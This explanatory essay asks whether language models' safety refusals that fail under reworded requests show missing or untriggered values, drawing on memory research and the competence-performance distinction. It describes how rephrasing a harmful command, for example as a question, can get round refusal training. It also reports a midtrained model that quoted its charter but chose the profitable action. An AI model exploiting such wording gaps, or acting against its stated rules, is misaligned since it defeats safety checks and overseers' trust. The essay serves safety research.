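# When trained safety behaviour depends on the wording of the input: missing values and untriggered values

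## How trained safety behaviour can depend on its cues

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text and then learn to behave as assistants. In the second stage, developers teach them to decline requests for harmful help. This training produces a *trained safety disposition*, a tendency to respond safely when a request or situation is harmful.

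That disposition can depend on wording. A model may refuse a harmful request phrased as a command, then answer when the user asks for the same thing in another grammatical form. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in all sixteen models they tested. The two requests differ in *surface form*, which is how a request is expressed (grammar, language, style, format) as opposed to what it asks for.

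OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports a related case. It compares how o3, one of the company's reasoning models, responded to two versions of a technical question on a subject with both legitimate and dangerous uses. o3 answered the first version in full but refused the second, which asked for the same information in words that hinted more openly at a bad purpose. In the published reasoning, o3 treats the first version as a design calculation, but checks the second against the content policy and decides to refuse. The two versions differ in more than grammar, and a hint of bad intent is a fair reason for more caution, but the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

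Such failures have two possible explanations. The model may never have acquired anything worth calling a value, so that its refusals always depended on features of the wording, or it may have acquired one that the second wording did not trigger. Which explanation is more plausible depends partly on how models learn to refuse.

### How developers train a model to refuse

*Pretraining* adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Midtraining* comes after pretraining but before the model learns to act as an assistant, and also uses documents rather than conversations. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used it in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* to expose models to texts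 about rules and motives meant to guide them later.

Models usually learn to refuse through fine-tuning on examples. Developers mix ordinary requests and good answers with harmful requests and sample refusals, then adjust the weights so that each word of the sample response becomes more probable, given the request and the words before it. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, a model can respond safely to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts even when refusals make up as little as 5 per cent of the examples.

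The next stage is preference training. The model receives two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and its weights shift to make that answer more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, often the last stage, the model writes its own answers and a program or a second model scores them.

Safety prompts were a small part of the training data published by the developers of Olmo 3, an open model. For the smaller of the two reasoning models, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists three safety collections that together supply 89,642 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning prompts, or about 4 per cent. At the preference stage, safety prompts make up 11,881 of 200,000, or about 6 per cent. For each of those prompts, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. On a harmful prompt, the model being trained therefore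 learned from whatever separates a strong model's reply from a weak model's, which need not be a judgement about harm.

Safety behaviour can evidently change under training that does not specifically target it. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety. The larger model's score on safety tests still rose during this stage, from 65.3 to 68.8, and reached 83.6 after a longer run on the same data.

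OpenAI scores safety during reinforcement learning. For GPT-5, one reward model rated how closely each answer followed the content policy, and another rated how helpful it was, each from 0 to 1. The reward was the product of the two ratings. Training for the earlier o3 model had centred on whether to comply with a request or refuse it.

No set of examples can cover every way of asking. Klerings and colleagues sorted the final sentences of English prompts in three open post-training collections and found that between 59 and 87 per cent were commands, depending on the collection and the stage. (The count takes in all prompts, harmless ones included, so it describes the general mix and only indirectly the refusal examples.)

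Baines and colleagues give two reasons for the failures of post-training: coverage is thin, and the data may fit several motives at once. Fine-tuning reduces the error on sample answers, and any feature that predicts refusal will help to reduce it. A *training cue* is a feature that regularly accompanied the safe response in training, whether or not it relates to harm. If nearly all the harmful examples are commands, the rule "refuse what is harmful" fits the training data no better than the rule "refuse what is harmful and phrased as a command".

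Models also make the opposite mistake, *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless request, and this suggests that they do learn such cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted features from harmful training examples that models had learned to associate with refusal. Harmless queries that a model rejected lay closer to these triggers in its internal representations than harmless queries that it accepted. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split sample refusals into a stock statement of refusal and the reasons for it. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and rarely compromised safety. The paper attributes the false refusals to the stock statements, which encourage models to rely on superficial cues. Neither result proves that the same models would miss a reworded harmful request, because a model can overreact to certain phrases and still recognise requests that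 are harmful.

In 2023, researchers studying jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round safety training, proposed the hypothesis of *mismatched generalization*, that safety training fails to carry over to some domain where the model still has abilities. Pretraining covers a wider range of languages, formats and styles than safety training does.

There is some evidence that safe conduct is also harder to carry over to new tasks than unsafe conduct, even when both are equally easy to learn. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained student systems to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher in drone navigation and language-model agent tasks. Training errors were similar for both kinds of teacher, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. These experiments varied the task rather than the wording, so they are more relevant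 to the hypothesis than to the puzzle of the two phrasings.

The effects of safety training do not always depend on the wording used in training. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes agents that could gain by exceeding their permissions. On 24 new tasks, safety training reduced these violations across differently worded but equivalent authorisations. When the authorisation was broadened, the agents used the additional permissions, which is evidence that training had not simply made them timid. This is only one fairly orderly setting, but it shows that sensitivity to surface wording is not inevitable.

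### Four explanations of a failure

Suppose, then, that a model refuses one wording and complies with another. At least four explanations are open.

The value may be missing. In that case, no cue would put the model in a state where it responds safely because of the harm. Its earlier refusals were responses to cues that happened to accompany harm in training, so without those cues, nothing else produces a refusal.

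The value may instead be present but untriggered. In that case, the model has a state that would produce the safe response because of the harm, but this input does not activate it. Memory researchers similarly distinguish availability (whether something is stored) from accessibility (whether the present cue can retrieve it), and linguists distinguish competence (an underlying capacity) from performance (what someone shows of that capacity on one occasion).

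*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives some support to this second explanation. It found separate internal signals for the harmfulness of a request and for the model's tendency to refuse it, and certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model that recognises harm but has no tendency to respond to it as harm would give the same measurements, and its value would be missing by the definition above. Much of the dispute between the first two explanations is about whether models that recognise harm are also disposed to act on it.

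A third possibility is that the model did not understand the input. It may have little training in the language of the request, or the format may obscure what the user wants. A model might also understand the request well enough to answer it but not recognize why the answer is dangerous. This is one possible explanation for how o3 handled the first version of its question.

Another aim may also have outweighed the value. Assistants also learn to be helpful and to follow instructions, and the 2023 work on jailbreaks listed such competing objectives as a separate cause of failure. Baines and colleagues observed something close to this in a fictional game where a model sends ships on trading runs and can either obey a charter or maximise profit. The model was midtrained on the charter, then trained with reinforcement learning on cases where both motives led to the same choice. Afterwards, it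 often drew on ideas from the charter in its written reasoning, sometimes repeating phrases word for word, but then picked the profitable ship. The model could plainly access the charter in these cases, even though the charter did not decide its action.

These explanations can combine. A request in an unfamiliar style might both weaken the signal of harm somewhat and strengthen the pull of helpfulness. A single answer would look the same whichever explanation or combination was correct.

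### Tools for looking inside a model

Outputs alone don't always show what caused a model's behaviour, so researchers also examine *activations*, the numbers a model computes while processing an input. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one request to the next. At each layer, they form a long list that can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space may track some property of the input or of the upcoming response.

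A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations for requests with known labels, fit the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the information can be read from the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this does not show that the model uses the information. Later layers may ignore it, or the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well there, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the activations encode the property.

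In *steering*, researchers intervene by adding a chosen direction to the model's activations, scaled to set its strength, and observe how the behaviour changes. They often find a direction for refusal by taking the average activations on requests the model refuses and subtracting the average on requests it answers. If adding this difference makes the model refuse, the direction has a causal influence on refusal. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found on one kind of input may not work on another, and that an intervention can disturb several features at once, so successful steering still leaves the mechanism partly unexplained.

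### Why the explanation matters

The four explanations call for different repairs. If a value is present but untriggered, developers can try to connect what the model already has. For example, the fine-tuning method *HARC* (2026) couples the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal, so that a strong harmfulness signal should also activate refusal. *Consistency training* starts from behaviour instead. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) gathered requests that a model refused when plain but answered when disguised, and trained on those pairs.

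If the value is missing, developers have to build it, either through more varied examples or through earlier training such as midtraining. If the model doesn't understand the input, it needs a better command of the language or format. If the model puts helpfulness ahead of safety, developers need to change the incentives. OpenAI tries to do this by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, so that an answer that clearly violates the policy earns no reward in training, however helpful it is.

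Fixing the behaviour does not show whether the value was missing or untriggered. Training on more varied refusal examples could create a missing value or attach new cues to an existing one, and the refusal rate would rise in either case.

Whether a model's refusals depend on wording also affects how far safety tests can be trusted. The test set that Klerings and colleagues started from contains 100 harmful requests, all originally written as commands. A model whose refusals rely on command form could easily pass such a test, and its score would be very little help in predicting how it treats other phrasings. Barez and colleagues make the more general point that two models with identical answers on a test may compute them in very different ways, one from features that hold up in new conditions and the other from a brittle shortcut.

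Training method is one source of such hidden differences. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three models to refuse: plain fine-tuning on examples, fine-tuning on examples that include a chain of reasoning, and preference training. The method changed how the models computed refusal internally, and training on reasoning produced a distinct pattern in all three models. No method combined refusal spread over many components, undiminished general ability and the option of correction through small edits. Two developers could therefore report the same refusal rate for models that fail on different wordings.

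## Memory experiments on people and animals

Psychologists faced a similar problem before language models existed. When a person fails to recall a word, either the word is no longer in memory or the question did not bring it to mind, and the failure looks the same in both cases. From the 1960s onwards, experimenters found ways to tell these cases apart. Several tests that researchers now run on models share the structure of those memory experiments and some of their weaknesses.

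### Availability and accessibility

*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) introduced the distinction between availability, which is whether memory holds an item, and accessibility, which is whether the present cue is enough to retrieve it. The experiment kept everything the same until recall and varied only the recall conditions.

They tested 948 high-school pupils in the Toronto area and analysed the results of 929. Each pupil heard one list of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into categories of one, two or four words. The recording named each category before its words (for example "crimes", followed by "treason" and "theft"). The pupils had to remember the words but not the category names. Afterwards, half of each class received a sheet of blank numbered lines, and the other half received a sheet listing the categories.

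Pupils given the category names recalled more words on all nine lists, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. It was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where the names added 19.8 words, or 126 per cent (roughly 35 words against 16). Both groups had heard the same recording under the same instructions, so they must have had about the same number of words in memory when the test began. The pupils without the names therefore had many words in memory that they could not produce.

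Everyone then took a second test with the category names supplied. Pupils who had taken the first test without the names improved significantly on eight of the nine lists, though they never quite caught up with the other group. Pupils who had the names both times averaged 21.17 words on the first test and 21.20 on the second, so a second attempt alone did not help.

Category names also help people guess, and Tulving and Pearlstone checked for this. On a list of 24 words in six categories, pupils given the names wrote down 3.1 more words than pupils without them, and got 1.7 more correct. Based on how often people produce each list word when given its category, lucky guesses would add about 0.16 correct words.

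The names mostly helped pupils recall words from categories they would otherwise have missed. When a pupil recalled at least one word from a category, they recalled an average of 2.32 words from it, with or without the names.

Even with cues, the pupils missed about a quarter of the words on the 48-category list. Those words may have been lost from memory, or the pupils may have needed better cues. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded only that one cannot infer what is in a person's memory from what that person recalls.

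### Which cues work

A cue related to a word does not always help people recall it. In experiments that Donald Thomson and Tulving published in 1970, people studied words next to weakly associated cue words. Those weak cues later helped recall a great deal, but each word's strongest associate, which people had not seen during study, helped no more than having no cue. Someone who has studied "cold" beside "ground" may therefore recall "cold" when given "ground" but not when given "hot".

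Tulving and Thomson developed this into the principle of *encoding specificity* in 1973. A cue helps recall to the extent that the person encoded it together with the thing to be recalled. Poirier, Nairne and colleagues point out in *Memory as Discrimination* (2012) that the original claim was that a cue cannot work unless it played a part in the encoding, however close its meaning is to that of the thing to be recalled. Later psychologists often took the principle to mean something stronger, that recall improves whenever the test resembles the original situation more closely.

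One odd consequence of the principle is that people can fail to recognise a word they can recall from another cue. In Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, 16 people learned 48 word pairs until they had gone through the list perfectly twice. They then took a recognition test on the second word of each pair, and failed to identify about 10 per cent of the words they had just recalled when given the first. The counterpart in a safety-trained model would be a request that states its harmful aim openly, but in a form that never accompanied refusals in training.

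Nairne (2002), in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, objected to the stronger reading. A closer match between study and test can improve memory, make no difference or make it worse. What counts, on this view, is how well the cue singles out its target from everything else that might come to mind. Poirier and colleagues express the idea as a choice rule:

P(E₁ | X) = s(X, E₁) / [s(X, E₁) + s(X, E₂) + … + s(X, Eₙ)]

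Here P is the probability that cue X retrieves event E₁, s is the similarity between the cue and an event, and E₂ to Eₙ are the competing events. For example, a cue with a similarity of 0.4 to its target and 0.1 to the only competitor retrieves the target with probability 0.8. A fuller cue, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, matches the target twice as well, but the probability falls to about 0.57.

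Poirier and colleagues used nonsense syllables to test whether a closer match between the test and the original display always makes retrieval easier. Students learned four syllables, each shown with three coloured shapes. Two of the shapes belonged to that syllable alone, and the third also appeared with another syllable. At test, the students saw some of the shapes and had to pick the syllable. Adding the shared shape to a unique one brought the test closer to the original display, but it slowed down the 24 students in the analysis. Adding a second unique shape had no reliable effect on speed. A further experiment with people's names and character traits found the same pattern. The first experiment shows that a closer match can make retrieval harder, but it doesn't show that retrieval can fail as a result, because students were more than 90 per cent accurate on average in every condition.

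Nairne's objection matters for the idea that refusals depend on command form. Most prompts in the open training collections are commands, and most of those are harmless. Command form therefore accompanies ordinary answers at least as often as refusals, so by the choice rule it should be a poor cue for refusal on its own. It could still matter in combination with harmful content, if the model learned to refuse harmful content phrased as a command.

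### Divers, virtual reality and everyday places

If cues work because people encode them along with the material, the surroundings might serve as cues too. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Godden and Baddeley published in 1975. Divers near Oban in Scotland heard lists of words either on land or about seven metres underwater. Four minutes later, they tried to recall the words in the same place or in the other one, and every diver did all four combinations. Recall was much better when the two places matched.

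Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, calculated from the published statistics that the effect had a Cohen's d of at least 2.7, meaning that the two averages differed by at least 2.7 standard deviations. Psychologists normally call 0.8 large. An effect of 2.7 should be easy to replicate, but Murre found no published replication, and Baddeley did not know of one either.

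Murre therefore repeated the experiment with 16 divers. The interaction between the place of learning and the place of recall, which tests whether matching places help, was not significant (F = 1.999, p = 0.163), and there was no trend in the expected direction. Divers recalled words learned on land about equally well in both places, and recalled words learned underwater better on land.

That analysis treated the four scores from each diver as if they came from different people. In a 2022 addendum, Murre reported a corrected analysis, prompted by Sean Mackinnon, in which the interaction is significant (p = 0.017). The pattern still differs from the one Godden and Baddeley described, so the replication failed under either analysis.

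Neither experiment is conclusive. Murre's divers were in a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep, which differs less from dry land than the sea off Oban does. They also completed all four conditions in about an hour and a half, instead of over four days, so earlier lists may have interfered with later ones. A television crew was filming them as well. For free recall in general, Murre gives a typical effect of around 0.25, roughly a tenth of the estimate for the original study, which suggests that if surroundings do serve as cues, they are usually weak.

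Places may work better as memory cues when people connect the material to them. In *Context-dependent memory effects in two immersive virtual reality environments*, Shin, Masís-Obando and colleagues (2020) sent 64 people to a virtual ocean floor or a virtual Mars. Participants found 48 words there and judged whether each item would help them survive in that place. In a surprise test, those who returned to the same environment recalled 32 per cent of the words, while those sent to the other one recalled 26 per cent. The advantage was significant only for items they had judged useful. This fits the idea that a place becomes a cue when people think about the material in terms of it, although Shin and colleagues did not directly manipulate whether people did so. They also mention an earlier virtual-reality study that used rapidly changing backgrounds and found no effect.

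Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Context-dependent memory in the real world*, tracked students' locations by phone for five weeks and then asked them where they had been at particular dates and times. The 47 students in the analysis answered more accurately when the right answer happened to be the place they were in (d = 0.49). The advantage was larger for rarely visited places (0.44) than for familiar ones (0.15), as Nairne's argument would suggest, since a rarely visited place is a cue to fewer events. However, some of the advantage could come from guessing, because a student who guessed their current location would be right on exactly the trials where the places matched.

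A surface feature may just have been present during a model's safety training, or the model may have learned to use it to work out how to respond. The studies of people suggest that these two cases can have very different effects.

### Extinction and renewal

Experiments on fear in animals resemble safety training more closely, because they study learned responses instead of lists of words. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone and then receives a mild electric shock. After several pairings, the rat freezes when it hears the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone repeatedly without the shock until the rat stops freezing, a procedure called *extinction*.

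The rat's learned connection between tone and shock must survive extinction at least in part, because the fear can return without any new pairing of the two. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) lists three ways this can happen. The fear may return after time passes (spontaneous recovery), after the animal receives a shock without the tone (reinstatement), or when the animal hears the tone outside the place where extinction happened (*renewal*).

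Researchers study renewal with three designs, named after the order of the contexts:

| Design | First learning | Extinction | Test | Return of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | Context A | Context B | Context A | Strong |
| ABC | Context A | Context B | Context C | Strong |
| AAB | Context A | Context A | Context B | Weaker, sometimes absent |

In all three designs, the fear response returns when the animal is tested outside the extinction context. Being back where it learned to be afraid can't fully explain this, because in the two designs other than ABA, the animal has never been in the test context before. The fear carries over to a new place fairly well, but the later learning that the tone is harmless does not.

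Why should the second lesson depend more on its context than the first? Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, offer an answer based on a standard learning rule. Each cue, including the room itself, has a weight. The animal's expectation of a shock is the sum of the weights of all the cues present, except that it cannot fall below zero. After each trial, the weights of those cues change in proportion to the prediction error:

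new weight = old weight + λ × (what happened − what the animal expected)

The learning rate λ is a small positive number, and "what happened" is 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock.

Suppose the tone has a weight of 1 when extinction begins, and the unfamiliar room has a weight of 0. The rat expects a shock and gets none, so both weights fall by the same amount on each trial. When the tone reaches 0.5 and the room −0.5, they cancel out. The rat then expects no shock, so there is no error left to learn from, and the tone keeps half of its original weight. That is enough to produce fear in any other room. The extinction room has become a safety signal, which prevents the original association from being unlearned further.

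The two lessons differ because of the pauses between tones. During the first lesson, the rat also spends time in the room with no tone and no shock. This lowers any weight the room has gained, so the tone ends up with most of the weight for predicting shocks. During extinction, the pauses do not correct the room's weight in the same way, because a room with a negative weight leads the rat to expect no shock, and it gets none.

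The context must do more than signal safety. Paskewitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which animals underwent extinction with one signal in one room and a second signal in another. When the experimenters swapped the rooms, fear returned, although both rooms should have been equally good safety signals. The context seems to affect what a particular signal means. This idea is central to an older account, which Gershman and colleagues trace to the psychologist Mark Bouton. In that account, extinction creates a second memory that competes with the first, and the context helps determine which one the animal retrieves. Before extinction, a signal has only one meaning, so the context isn't needed to select between memories.

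A context can be as small as the background colour of a screen. Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, trained seven pigeons to choose between pictures on touchscreens in a large arena. Both the location in the arena and the background colour of the screen changed between first learning and extinction. For the test, the experimenters restored only one of the two. When the colour stayed on screen throughout each trial, restoring it produced more renewal of the extinguished behaviour than restoring the location, which had its own lighting and a large landmark. The colour was a weaker context when it appeared only at the start of a trial. An experimenter therefore cannot assume which features an animal will treat as the context, and the same caution seems reasonable for the grammar or format of a request.

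### Making extinction carry over

Carrying out extinction in several contexts might make it less dependent on any one of them. Under the learning rule above, once the rat expects no shock in the first room, further trials there teach it nothing, but trials in a new room still can. If the tone leaves the first room with a weight of 0.5, a second, unfamiliar room starts at 0, so the rat expects a shock again and the tone loses more weight. The tone would leave that room at 0.25 and a third at 0.125. These figures are calculated from the rule, not measured in animals, and they leave out the competition between memories that Bouton describes.

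The other approach is to present a cue from the extinction context in other contexts. In a 1994 experiment by Brooks and Bouton, rats learned in one context that a tone predicted food, then underwent extinction in another, where a light sometimes came on before the tone. When the rats were back in the first context, the old response returned, but less strongly if the experimenters also presented the light.

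Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa (2025), in *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal*, tried something similar with people. Students judged how likely particular foods were to cause illness in fictional restaurants. They first learned that a food made customers ill and then, in the same restaurant, that it no longer did. Some students saw a neon picture on the screen during this second phase. In a new restaurant, expectations of illness rose again among students who were seeing the picture for the first time. Students who had seen it on every trial of the second phase did not differ significantly from a group that had never changed restaurant. When the picture had appeared on only three quarters of those trials, it did not detectably reduce the rise.

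The evidence for the reminder is limited. Among the 68 students in the analysis, the difference between those who had a reminder and those for whom the picture was new was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Studies of people who fear spiders or public speaking have found small effects or none. Gámez and colleagues suggest that the reminders in those studies were too loosely connected to the treatment, which is plausible but still needs to be tested.

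### Telling a lost memory from an unreached one

The most direct method is to restore the cue and see whether the memory comes back, as Tulving and Pearlstone did. A recent experiment on fruit flies shows how well this can work and what can go wrong. In *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila*, Yang, Zattera and colleagues (2026) exposed flies once to an odour together with electric shocks. The flies avoided the odour at first, but a day later the avoidance was undetectable. Two or three one-minute exposures to the odour in the training chamber, without shocks, brought it back. Flies that went through the same procedure without ever being shocked did not start avoiding the odour, so the reminders alone had not created the avoidance.

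Changing the lighting or texture of the chamber during the reminders prevented the memory from recovering, while changing the temperature did not. An experimenter who had tried only a chamber with different lighting or texture would have wrongly concluded that the memory was gone. Failure to restore a memory is therefore much weaker evidence that it is lost than success is that it survived. Success can also mislead, because Yang and colleagues found that altered reminders could produce false memories. Any method that relies on reminders needs an independent record of what the animal originally learned.

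A second method bypasses the cue and directly stimulates the *engram*, the physical trace of a memory in the brain. In genetically modified mice, researchers can tag the cells that are active during an experience so that light will later make them fire. Sarma, Paraciani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, used this technique to study how mice remember each other. A mouse normally spends more time with a stranger than with a cagemate, but a day after meeting the stranger it divides its time about equally between the two. Mice kept awake for six hours after the first meeting still treated the other mouse as a stranger the next day. When the researchers stimulated the tagged cells shortly before the test, the sleep-deprived mice behaved as if they recognised the other mouse.

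Each group had 9 to 12 mice. Mice that received the light but lacked the light-sensitive protein showed no recovery, so the light alone was not responsible. The measure is slightly awkward because recognition shows up as a lack of preference, and general confusion might look similar. Sarma and colleagues report that they could retrieve individual memories selectively, which is evidence against confusion. They raise a more serious doubt themselves. They believe that the memory survived in a weakened state and that stimulation may strengthen the weakened connections, in which case the method partly repairs the memory it is supposed to detect.

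Other experiments have recovered memories that seemed absent from behaviour alone. Colón, Famuyide and Eisch (2026), in *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, review studies in which stimulation recovered infant memories in adult mice, and fear memories after a drug had disrupted their consolidation. But they also describe an experiment in which reactivating tagged cells created a false memory, so artificial stimulation can produce behaviour that the animal's own experience would not have.

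It is also not entirely clear which cells count as engram cells. According to *Engram neurons* (Guskjolen and Cembrowski, 2023), researchers usually require at least two of four properties: activity during learning, a lasting physical change, renewed activity during recall, and being necessary or sufficient for recall. Two research teams can therefore both claim to have found an engram on rather different evidence. Guskjolen and Cembrowski regard the engram as partly hypothetical, something that must exist but that neuroscientists are only beginning to understand.

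*Savings*, the third kind of evidence, means faster relearning of something that seemed forgotten. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the measure in 1885, using himself as the subject. He learned lists of syllables, waited, and recorded how much less time it took to learn them again:

savings = (original learning time − relearning time) / original learning time

After a month, Ebbinghaus could still relearn a list in about a fifth less time than he first took to learn it. Murre and a colleague repeated the experiment and obtained a similar forgetting curve.

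Yang and colleagues took trained flies that had forgotten to avoid an odour and gave them a version of the training too weak to produce detectable avoidance by itself. The avoidance returned, so some trace of the earlier training must have contributed. The kind of trace is harder to identify, because retraining also supplies the odour and the chamber, which act as reminders. People may relearn a list faster simply because they have become better at learning lists, so a fair test compares relearning with learning new material of the same kind. Even then, savings in relearning show only that something remains, which may be much less than the original memory.

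The fourth method is to test whether the same items fail each time. The neuropsychologists Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice, who studied patients with damaged knowledge of word meanings, proposed that failures should vary between occasions if the problem is access, but stay the same if the knowledge is lost from storage. Suppose a patient fails on 50 of 100 words in each of two sessions. If knowledge of those words is lost, the same 50 should fail both times. If each word instead has an independent 50% chance of failing in each session, only about 25 should fail both times.

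Healthy memory also varies, so a patient's results need to be compared with normal variation. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment by Tulving in which people studied a list and recalled it three times in succession, and only about half of the words came back on all three tests. Both halves of the criterion are also uncertain. A damaged trace might work on some days and fail on others, and an access problem would look stable if the same obstacle were present every time. In the Toronto experiment, a pupil without category names might well have missed the same words repeatedly, although the right cue would have brought them back.

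Averages can also hide inconsistent recall. A group may recall the same number of words on two tests while individual people recall different words each time, so the criterion requires comparing results item by item. Refusal rates can also stay constant while the model refuses different requests.

### What carries over to trained networks

The basic design carries over very well to language models. Tulving and Pearlstone had to assume that two groups of pupils had stored about the same amount. A researcher can instead give both wordings to one model with fixed weights, each in a fresh conversation so that one test does not affect the next. Any difference in response must then come from the input or from chance in how the model generates its answer.

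Experiments on models also need controls. Reminders did not create avoidance in flies that had never received shocks, which showed that the reminders were not enough by themselves. The equivalent control for a model is one that never went through safety training. If a cue or an intervention makes that model refuse too, the refusal is little evidence of what safety training left behind.

Renewal suggests a loose parallel with safety training. Models learn to refuse only after pretraining. If this later learning depends more on its context, refusals should fail on unfamiliar wordings while the ability to answer survives, which roughly matches the hypothesis of mismatched generalization. The parallel is loose because a rat in an extinction experiment learns one lesson and then the opposite one in separate phases, while a model is usually trained on safety examples and ordinary requests in the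 same stage. The model may also never have learned to answer a particular harmful request. Spontaneous recovery has no close equivalent in a model with fixed weights, since the passage of time alone does not change it.

The largest difference is in what there is to retrieve. A pupil who recalls "treason" remembers it from a particular event, and the experimenter knows that the word was on the list. A model's refusal comes from a *policy*, a general way of turning inputs into responses that training has built into the weights. The model can therefore refuse a request it has never seen, without recalling any training example. When it answers a request it should have refused, the policy may not cover that case, so there may be no stored item that the wording failed to retrieve.

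For this reason, the most convincing test in memory research is much less informative about values. Restoring the category name showed that "treason" was available. Changing a harmful request back into a command may likewise restore the refusal, but this would happen whether the model refuses because of the harm or has merely learned to refuse such content when it is phrased as a command. Training had a lasting effect in either case, but whether that effect is a value depends on what the model is responding to when it refuses.

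## Competence, performance and having a value

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and *performance*, the use of that language in concrete situations. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" or lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because of lapses of attention and limited working memory, even though they know the grammar. By contrast, someone who speaks only English fails to understand a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

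Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish competence from performance when they compare people with machines. Psychologists who study infants and animals consider what else a test required before they treat a failure as proof that an ability is absent. Firestone asks for the same care with machines, which take in information and give answers under different constraints from people.

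### Hidden abilities and shortcuts

Infants have some knowledge of gravity that their clumsy handling of toys conceals. They drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore tested them with puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants looked measurably longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

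A fairer test can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised around people do not learn to speak, but this may be because they have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone treats this as better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak was, though other obstacles may have remained.

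Good performance can also be misleading. Many image-recognition networks correctly label photographs of elephants, but when researchers tested them on an image of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, most labelled it "elephant" because they relied on texture. Texture and shape nearly always agree in ordinary photographs, so a high score on those photographs does not show which one a network uses. In roughly the same way, a safety-trained model could respond to a cue that accompanied harm in training rather than to the harm itself.

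The researchers also trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the right label, and these networks learned to use shape. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along, but that their training had never required it. The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that networks of this design can learn to use shape. Retraining changes the weights, so it cannot show what the original networks could do. For the same reason, further refusal training cannot show what a model valued beforehand.

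### Moral competence in language models

Julia Haas and colleagues applied Chomsky's distinction to morality in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. They define moral performance as producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, according to the news site of a co-author's university (UAB Reporter, 2026).

Haas and colleagues mainly argue that a right answer can come from the wrong process, which they call the *facsimile problem*. When a person judges moral questions well, we usually explain this by the person's understanding, so we treat good answers as evidence of understanding. A language model can also succeed by drawing on its training data, which contain the standard test questions, the accepted answers and a great deal of commentary on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that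 it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) adds that nothing in a model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer displays.

Refusals have the same problem. In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) points out that one model may refuse after considering the consequences, while another refuses because a keyword triggered a filter, and an observer sees the same refusal. Fukui, a psychiatrist who has long treated sex offenders, compares this with patients who master the vocabulary of a treatment programme while their behaviour stays the same. Clinicians regard such fluency as a warning sign. Fukui tries to measure the difference in models by counting key phrases, but the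 counts are exploratory and a model could produce the phrases without deliberating, so the comparison with patients is more useful than the measurements.

Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on new questions and varying both the features that matter morally and those that do not. For example, a lie to one's spouse is easier to justify if it protects a surprise party, but no easier on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A competent model's judgement should therefore depend on the party but not on the day. Rewording a harmful command as a question with the same meaning is also a morally irrelevant change, so it should not affect the model's judgement either.

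Models have often failed such checks. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the wording of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's significantly less well, although the size of the drop varied between models. The models and the people evidently responded differently to the changes, as one would expect if the earlier agreement had depended partly on familiar wording.

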